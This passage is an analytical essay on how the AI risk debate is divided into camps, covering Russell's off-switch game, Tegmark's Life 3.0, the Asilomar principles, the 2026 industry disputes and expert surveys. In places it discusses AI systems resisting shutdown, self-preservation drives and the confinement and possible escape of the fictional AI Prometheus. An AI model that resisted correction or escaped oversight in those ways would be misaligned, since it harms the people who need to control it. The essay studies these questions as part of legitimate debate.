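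Russell proposes building machines that are uncertain about what people want. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues analyzed a robot that does not know the value, *U*, that an action would have for a human. The robot can act at once, which has an expected value of E[*U*], switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action and let the human decide. A human who knows *U* will allow the action only if *U* is positive, so proposing it is worth E[max(*U*, 0)], which is never less than the value of either other option.

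Suppose a robot estimates a 60 percent chance that an action is worth +10 to the human and a 40 percent chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 6 − 4 = 2. Waiting for the human's decision has an expected value of 6, because the human blocks the action whenever it would do harm. The robot therefore does better by leaving the human able to switch it off.

The result assumes that the robot is unsure whether the action is good, since otherwise it would gain nothing by waiting, and that the human doesn't often make mistakes, since otherwise waiting could be worse than acting. A superintelligence might well know more than people about what would be good for them, which would weaken both assumptions. Russell has shown that a machine can have a reason to accept correction, but not that machines will still have that reason as they become more capable.

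### What a modest premium buys

The movement's more general argument, the comparison with home insurance, doesn't depend on Russell's design. For Tegmark, a "non-negligible" risk is enough to justify modest spending, and whether a risk is non-negligible depends on what the research costs and how much it achieves.

The table compares two cases for a research program that costs $1 billion and removes one hundredth of the risk. Both figures are invented. In the first case, a forecaster, also invented, gives AGI a 15 percent chance of arriving this century and a 10 percent chance of killing everyone if it does. The second case uses the figure Andrew Ng gave the US Senate forum, one in 10 million. The calculation counts only the eight billion people now alive.

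| | Invented forecaster | Ng's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI causes extinction this century | 1.5 percent | 0.00001 percent |
| Expected deaths | 120 million | 800 |
| Expected deaths prevented by the program | 1.2 million | 8 |
| Cost per death prevented | About $830 | $125 million |

US government agencies typically value preventing one death at somewhat more than $10 million. At $10 million, the program is worth its cost if the risk of extinction exceeds about one in 800,000. The argument therefore holds for the invented forecaster and for almost anyone else who takes the danger at all seriously, but not for Ng, unless he also counts future generations or thinks the research would help in other ways.

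The comparison with insurance makes safety research seem more reliable than it has been shown to be. An insurer is bound by contract to pay after a fire, while safety research is more like a sprinkler system that nobody has tested. If it removed a millionth of the risk rather than a hundredth, the cost per death prevented would be ten thousand times higher. The argument also supports only cheap measures, so it can't by itself justify halting AI development, which would cost far more than a billion dollars.

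### The Asilomar principles and the problem of control

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held a second conference, at Asilomar in California, where the participants drew up a program for the movement. The organizers kept only principles that at least 90 percent of them supported, which left 23. Five deal with research, thirteen with ethics and values, and five with longer-term issues. The first principle makes beneficial intelligence the goal of research. Others are that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety in a race, and that systems that improve or copy themselves should be under strict controls. The last is that superintelligence should serve widely shared ethical ideals and benefit all of humanity, which goes further than the institute's 2015 open letter.

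Kurzweil took part in a panel on superintelligence there with Musk and Russell, so more than one camp was represented. But under one principle, humans should choose whether to delegate decisions to AI systems, and the systems should pursue objectives humans have chosen, whereas Page's free digital minds would pursue their own. The principles are much vaguer about which ethical ideals are widely shared and what should happen if a company ignores them.

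A reviewer for Publishers Weekly raised a more basic problem, that Tegmark calls for research on keeping superintelligent machines under control while admitting that controlling them will be almost impossible. The fictional story that opens *Life 3.0* supports the complaint. In it, the Omega Team secretly builds a self-improving AI called Prometheus and keeps it off the internet. They run the programs it writes inside a sealed virtual machine and erase the memory after each task. They even give up the hugely profitable market for computer games, because a game needs full access to the player's computer and might let Prometheus escape. Later in the book, Tegmark describes several ways it could get out anyway.

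The reviewer's point is a strong objection to this kind of control, in which people confine a machine whose goals may conflict with theirs. Tegmark puts more hope in what he calls friendly AI, a superintelligence whose goals match ours, so that we don't need to confine it. But he divides the task of building one into three unsolved problems: getting a machine to learn our goals, to adopt them, and to keep them as it improves itself. The research is worth doing if those problems might have solutions. Someone who shares his doubts about confinement and has little hope for friendly AI could reasonably conclude that nobody should build a superintelligence.

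### Good for whom?

So far "good" has meant roughly what Musk and Russell mean by it, an outcome that humans survive and enjoy. The word has the same meaning in the caption to Tegmark's diagram, where the question is whether AGI will be good "for humanity." Page and Sutton are asking whether it will be good for the universe. The answers can differ, as two of the twelve futures in Tegmark's fifth chapter show. In "Conquerors," AI gets rid of humans because it sees them as a threat or a nuisance. In "Descendants," AI also replaces humans, but gently, and the last people regard the machines with pride, as parents might regard a child who surpasses them. No humans are left at the end of either future, but Moravec would call the second one good.

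If the caption's question is taken literally, a successionist who expects humans to disappear should probably answer that AGI will be bad for humanity. That answer would group him with the Luddites, who oppose the machines he welcomes. Tegmark's scheme can place him among the utopians only if "good" means good overall rather than good for humanity.

Sutton suggests a way around this. He told Patel that we can choose whether to regard AIs as part of humanity, as offspring whose achievements we should celebrate. If they are part of humanity, a future full of them could be good for humanity even if everyone with a human body had died. Patel answered that the Nazis were human too, and that people would still worry about handing power to a generation of them. He is right that kinship matters much less than what the successors would value and do, which is also what Russell asks about.

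It also matters whether digital minds would experience anything. At dinner in Napa, Page dismissed the question of whether machines would necessarily be conscious as a red herring. Tegmark agrees that consciousness is irrelevant to the danger, since an unconscious machine can also kill people. But it matters to a successionist, because if the digital minds that replace humanity feel nothing, a galaxy full of them would contain no happiness. Page's position therefore depends on their being conscious, unless he has another account of why their existence would be good.

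People also judge an outcome by comparing it with the alternatives they expect. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes a conversation with an employee of a large AI company who expects a superintelligence to rule humanity permanently. He said this wasn't his preferred outcome but was much better than everyone dying, which he feared most. Teslo found that many people in San Francisco regard rule by a benevolent AI as one of the better possibilities. They could call that same future good or bad, depending on which alternative they compare it with.

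In *Superintelligence survey*, an open online questionnaire accompanying his book, Tegmark (2017) asked people whether they wanted superintelligence, who should control it, whether they would want an AI helper to be conscious, and which of his twelve futures they preferred. The institute charted the answers of the first 14,866 people. Because respondents chose to take part, and many presumably found the survey through the book or the institute, their answers don't show what the wider public wants. But the survey separates issues that the three-camp scheme combines. For example, a respondent could want superintelligence, human control over it and the spread of life through the cosmos, but if Page was right about digital minds, she would have to give up at least one of these.

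## People and groups the three camps do not fit

In October 2025, Tegmark wrote in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* that the community, his own side of the debate, had increasingly split into two camps. Camp A wants to "race to superintelligence safely." Its members argue that superintelligence is inevitable because of capitalism, weak regulation or China, so their own company or country should build it first. Camp B wants nobody to race, because the result could be uncontrollable machines, tyranny or extinction.

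Members of Camp A and Camp B can give the same answers to the two questions in *Life 3.0*, agreeing that AGI is likely this century and that a good outcome depends on safety work. They disagree about whether to build superintelligence before that work is done, a question the 2017 scheme doesn't cover.

This was easy to miss in 2023, when people from both camps signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The signers included Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI. The statement Tegmark promoted in 2025 called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. He invited the heads of all the leading US AI companies to sign, and none did.

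Many commenters on Tegmark's post disliked the division. One wanted governments to coordinate a slowdown, but also wanted safety research in case they failed, and thought a relatively responsible company shouldn't stop on its own. This combines something close to Camp B's view of what the world should do with Camp A's view of what one company should do. Another, who apparently worked at OpenAI, refused to sign, arguing that nobody agrees on what counts as superintelligence and that a ban would drive development into secrecy. Tegmark had already answered the first point by comparing the ban to laws against child pornography, whose exact terms experts settled only after the public agreed some law was necessary. The comparison is imperfect because a developer could cross an ill-defined threshold to superintelligence by accident.

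Other commenters thought that asking people which side they were on would harden the sides. One person replied to *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* that two incompatible strategies don't make two groups, because many people are unsure and could still change their minds. *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a longer response, describes the camps as plans. Plan 1 is to stop the race by international agreement, and Plan 2 is to make superintelligence go well even if the race continues. The essay argues that the two are "not opposed to each other," since a person can hope for a treaty and prepare for its failure. This is true of a researcher, who can both study safety and sign a petition, but less so of a company, because each stronger model it releases gives its rivals a reason to hurry.

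### From safety grants to a ban

Tegmark's own views have changed a lot. In 2015 his institute was distributing Musk's money for safety research. By July 2022, when Wiblin and Harris published a podcast interview with him, he was gloomy. He said it was "hard to envision" humanity deciding to stop for a while and make AI safe. He had hoped that powerful AI would be harder to build, leaving more time for safety work, and that people would understand how it worked. Instead, companies had built it by enlarging networks that nobody understood, which he called the worst-case scenario.

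Less than nine months later, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. More than 30,000 people signed it, but the laboratories did not pause. The 2025 statement went further by calling for a prohibition with no end date, only conditions for lifting it.

Throughout these years Tegmark gave the same answers to his two questions, but he changed his mind about how much time was left and what to do with it. The 2017 scheme therefore puts him in the same camp both when he gave out grants and now that he wants a ban.

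Although Tegmark now supports a ban on superintelligence, he doesn't fit his own definition of a Luddite, someone who opposes AI and is convinced that the outcome will be bad. He wants companies to go on building powerful, controllable AI tools for science and medicine, and he would lift the ban once superintelligence met agreed safety standards. He compares these standards to the rule that companies can't sell a drug until it has passed clinical trials, and supporting that rule doesn't make someone an opponent of medicine. But regulators have approved thousands of drugs, whereas Tegmark concedes that it is controversial whether superintelligence can ever meet the standards. If it can't, the ban would be permanent, and he and the Luddites would want the same policy on superintelligence.

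Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is harder to place. He and Eliezer Yudkowsky argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. That is nearly the Luddite answer to the second question, yet their institute spent most of its history on safety research. The original Luddites, textile workers of the 1810s, mostly attacked particular machines that employers were using to cut wages, so the word's older sense fits supporters of a ban better than Tegmark's definition does.

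### The alliances of 2026

On September 12, 2026, Amodei called on AI companies to slow down. A few days earlier, the researcher Jacob Coxon had left Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives," according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Altman and Musk soon said they agreed with Amodei. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest laboratories all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

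The 2017 scheme would place these men in the beneficial-AI movement, but it can't explain why they were building the technology they wanted to slow down. Camp A's reasoning explains this better, because a company that expects its rivals to continue can favor a slowdown for everyone and still refuse to stop alone. But Tegmark expected Camp A to prefer voluntary commitments to binding law, and by October Anthropic had drafted a bill. The dispute had moved from whether to have a law to what it should contain, and the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) objects that the leaked draft would weaken state laws and do too little about catastrophic risks.

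On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of racing to be the first to build AI that can improve itself, while warning that such AI could escape human control. It also accuses the company of using a reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public. More than 1,000 people had signed the statement by November 24, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

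Tegmark and Guillaume Verdon, the founder of effective accelerationism, both signed. Other signers included Soares, Gary Marcus, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who worked with Russell on the off-switch problem. Tegmark called Anthropic "the most guilty of all the AI companies" on self-improvement, and said it warned the public of extinction while boasting to investors of a competitive advantage. Anthropic's defenders could answer that its warnings and its work are consistent if rivals would build the same systems with less care. This is again Camp A's argument, which depends on whether a leading company slows the race or speeds it up.

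The best defense of the three camps is that they sort people by their forecasts, not their alliances. People with opposite beliefs can want the same thing for different reasons. An accelerationist who trusts competition can object to one company gathering too much power, while Soares objects to anyone building superintelligence. In a statement reported in *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026), Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, said that the signers "disagree on almost everything." This defense works, but it makes the scheme less useful, because a legislator who wants to know who will support a bill would learn little from asking people when they expect AGI and whether they think it will be good.

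### Critics of present harms and corporate power

Some critics object to the questions themselves. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru co-led Google's AI ethics team until she lost her job in a dispute over a paper about the risks of large language models. After the 2023 pause letter, she and three colleagues replied that it focused on imagined future dangers and neglected the harm companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers and concentrating power.

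In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres make the broader argument that seven movements share members and ideas, and that they descend from twentieth-century eugenics. TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four look forward to technology transforming humans or spreading intelligence through space. Rationalism here means an online community devoted to clear thinking, much of it about AI. Effective altruists try to do as much good as possible with limited resources, and longtermists give great weight to people who may live far in the future.

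On this view, utopians and safety advocates are two wings of one ideology. Both expect AGI to bring either paradise or extinction, so both treat it as the most important thing in the world. This belief justifies spending vast sums on building or controlling AGI, and it makes discrimination, low-paid data work and environmental damage seem minor. Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument. An engineer can test a bridge because she knows what loads it must carry, but nobody can specify all the tests needed for a system meant to do any task. They conclude that AGI is inherently unsafe and that companies should build systems with defined purposes.

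The claim of a shared ideology is partly right. Tegmark wants life to spread through the cosmos almost as much as Page does, and Bostrom, whose work shaped the safety movement, calls himself a transhumanist. But several writers have objected to the grouping. Ozy Brennan argued in the magazine *Asterisk* that it treats quite different philosophies as a single movement. Oliver Habryka, who runs the rationalist forum LessWrong, said he had never met a cosmist, despite supposedly being great friends with them. Eli Sennesh and James Hughes pointed out that some of the seven philosophies contradict each other. Even if historians accepted that the seven share an origin in eugenics, that wouldn't show whether a superintelligence would be dangerous. The engineering argument is stronger because it doesn't depend on this ancestry. It also has much in common with Tegmark's current preference for controllable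 tools.

In a review of *Life 3.0* for New Left Review, Leonardo Impett writes that it would be a mistake to think the movement "emerged organically among concerned engineers working in machine-learning laboratories." He attributes it to cosmologists and other popularizers, along with some wealthy industrialists, and complains that the book has more detail about the Milky Way than about machine learning or its role in capitalism.

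Impett is largely right about how the worry about AI risk began. Two of the five founders of Tegmark's institute were physicists and one was a software millionaire, and Tegmark says many AI researchers dismissed talk of risk at the time. But the worry has since spread to the laboratories. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, most of them academics with no company affiliation. Over half gave at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, and 72 percent wanted safety research to have a higher priority. This counts against the idea that the worry is only a hobby of cosmologists or a sales pitch.

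Impett also disputes Tegmark's argument about embodiment. Tegmark argues that intelligence needs no body, because any universal computer can run the same computation. Impett replies that the claim about computers is a theorem, but that it doesn't show a machine could learn about the world from Wikipedia and Twitter without touching anything. Language models have since learned far more from text than many people thought possible, though their difficulties with physical work suggest that he is still partly right.

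Tegmark could fairly say that his scheme was meant to cover AGI, not every dispute over AI. He would have more trouble counting Gebru as a techno-skeptic, because techno-skeptics are calm and she isn't. Her case also doesn't depend on when AGI arrives. She could accept that it will arrive in 2035 and still object to who will own it. Cal Newport, a computer scientist, is also hard to place. In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, he blames the companies' "reckless experiments" on their pursuit of something he doesn't expect them to achieve. In the 2017 scheme, people who don't expect superhuman AI have nothing to worry about, but Newport worries because other people do expect it.

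Tegmark shares some of these concerns. In 2022 he compared the technology companies to Big Tobacco and asked listeners to imagine their least favorite political leader in charge of whichever organization had the best AI. Torres, who signed the November statement as an "Anti-TESCREAL Activist," appears on the same list as Tegmark, Soares and Verdon.

### Other ways to sort the debate

In *The New York Times*, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders proposed three different factions: doomsayers, who fear extinction; reformers, who want to fix present harms; and warriors, who talk about national security and competition with China (*The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, 2023). Their division adds a place for reformers and for people who want to build AI quickly mainly because China might do it first, but it has none for utopians or techno-skeptics.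 Schneier and Sanders say they agree with the reformers, so like Tegmark they belong to one of their own factions.

Another common scheme divides people into doomers, worriers and dismissers according to how likely they think an AI catastrophe is. It separates Soares from Russell, unlike Tegmark's 2017 scheme, but it groups together dismissers with different views. Some think dangerous AI is centuries away, some think it will be easy to control, some dislike every proposed regulation, and a few wouldn't much mind if machines replaced humans.

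Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, ask whether AGI will transform society, not whether it will be good. "Transformationalists" think it will transform society, and "skeptics" doubt it. Strong transformationalists such as Kurzweil consider the change inevitable, while weak ones such as Bostrom consider it only likely. This distinction reflects how confident people are, which Tegmark's scheme leaves out. It also helps to explain the split in his movement. Fisher and Severini argue that belief in a coming transformation creates pressure to get there first, and Camp A reasons this way. Someone who thinks superintelligence is likely but not inevitable has more reason to try to prevent it.

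| Groups | What divides them | People who end up together |
|---|---|---|
| Digital utopians, techno-skeptics, beneficial-AI movement | When AGI will come and whether it will be good | Amodei, who builds advanced AI, and Tegmark, who wants a ban on superintelligence |
| Camp A, Camp B | Whether to race to superintelligence | Those who want it later and those who never want it |
| Doomsayers, reformers, warriors | Which danger matters most | Those who fear extinction and build AI, and those who fear it and don't |
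| Doomers, worriers, dismissers | How likely a catastrophe is | Brooks and the successionists |
| Transformationalists, skeptics | Whether AGI will transform society | Page, Russell and Soares |

A public debate in June 2023 shows why a two-sided format confuses people. Yoshua Bengio and Tegmark argued that AI research poses an existential threat, and Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued that it does not. *The “public debate” about AI is confusing for the general public* describes LeCun and Mitchell as one "booster" and one "realist" who agreed on that question but disagree about much else.

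### Do experts form camps at all?

All these schemes rest on their inventors' impressions, but Severin Field looked for groups in survey answers. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and received 111 responses. The respondents rated their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale, read a short article, and rated the statements again.

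Field found that beliefs about AI tended to form two clusters. In the first, AI is a controllable tool. People who thought future AIs would have no goals of their own also tended to think that we can always turn them off, that others overstate the catastrophic risks, and that companies should build AGI soon. In the second, AI is an uncontrollable agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself, and researchers should worry about catastrophe. The tool view closely matches the view of the people Tegmark mentioned in an interview but left out of his book.

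But correlated beliefs don't prove that there are two kinds of people, because a smooth range of opinion from relaxed to alarmed would produce the same correlations. The sample was also small, only about a tenth of those invited replied, and most of the few safety researchers in it came from a fellowship program in which Field was taking part.

Two of Field's results do not fit the three camps. First, 42 percent of respondents agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, while 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. These figures add up to 119 percent, so if the same people answered both questions, at least 19 percent agreed with both. Those respondents sound like techno-skeptics on the first question and members of the beneficial-AI movement on the second, perhaps because they had in mind catastrophes that don't require AGI.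 Second, 57 percent thought that some AIs, now or in the future, might have a welfare that we should care about, but this belief had little connection with the others. Sympathy for digital minds, which is very important to Page, therefore did not distinguish a group of digital utopians from other respondents.

Field suggests that many skeptics simply haven't encountered the arguments. Sixty-three percent of respondents knew no more than the name of "instrumental convergence," the idea that AIs with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on. Those who knew more about it were less likely to think that the risks are overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in answers. People who are already worried may also read more about safety, and the articles changed few respondents' minds.

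Longer exposure didn't help much either. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people concerned about AI and 11 skeptics, nine of whom were "superforecasters" with excellent records at predicting world events. Over eight weeks the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* gives the median forecasts:

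| | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| Powerful AI exists by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| AI does severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |
| AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

The organizers chose people who disagreed, so the study can't show how common either view is, but it does show what they disagreed about. Both groups expected AI to outperform humans in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields this century, so Tegmark's first question wouldn't have separated them if it were asked about roughly human-level AI. Their estimates of when AI would take over from humans differed by 405 years. The skeptics resemble Tegmark's techno-skeptics only if "superhuman AGI" means machines that run the world.

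The two groups also reasoned differently. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted long theoretical arguments, while the concerned participants pointed to the many large mammals that died out when humans arrived. Both groups would learn something if evaluators found, by 2030, that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. But the answer to even one of the best questions of this kind would close only about 5 percent of the gap between the groups on average.

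Neither study sorted people by Tegmark's two questions together. Katja Grace has surveyed thousands of AI researchers about both when advanced AI will arrive and how good or bad its effects will be, so her data could show whether the answers cluster into three groups or spread evenly.
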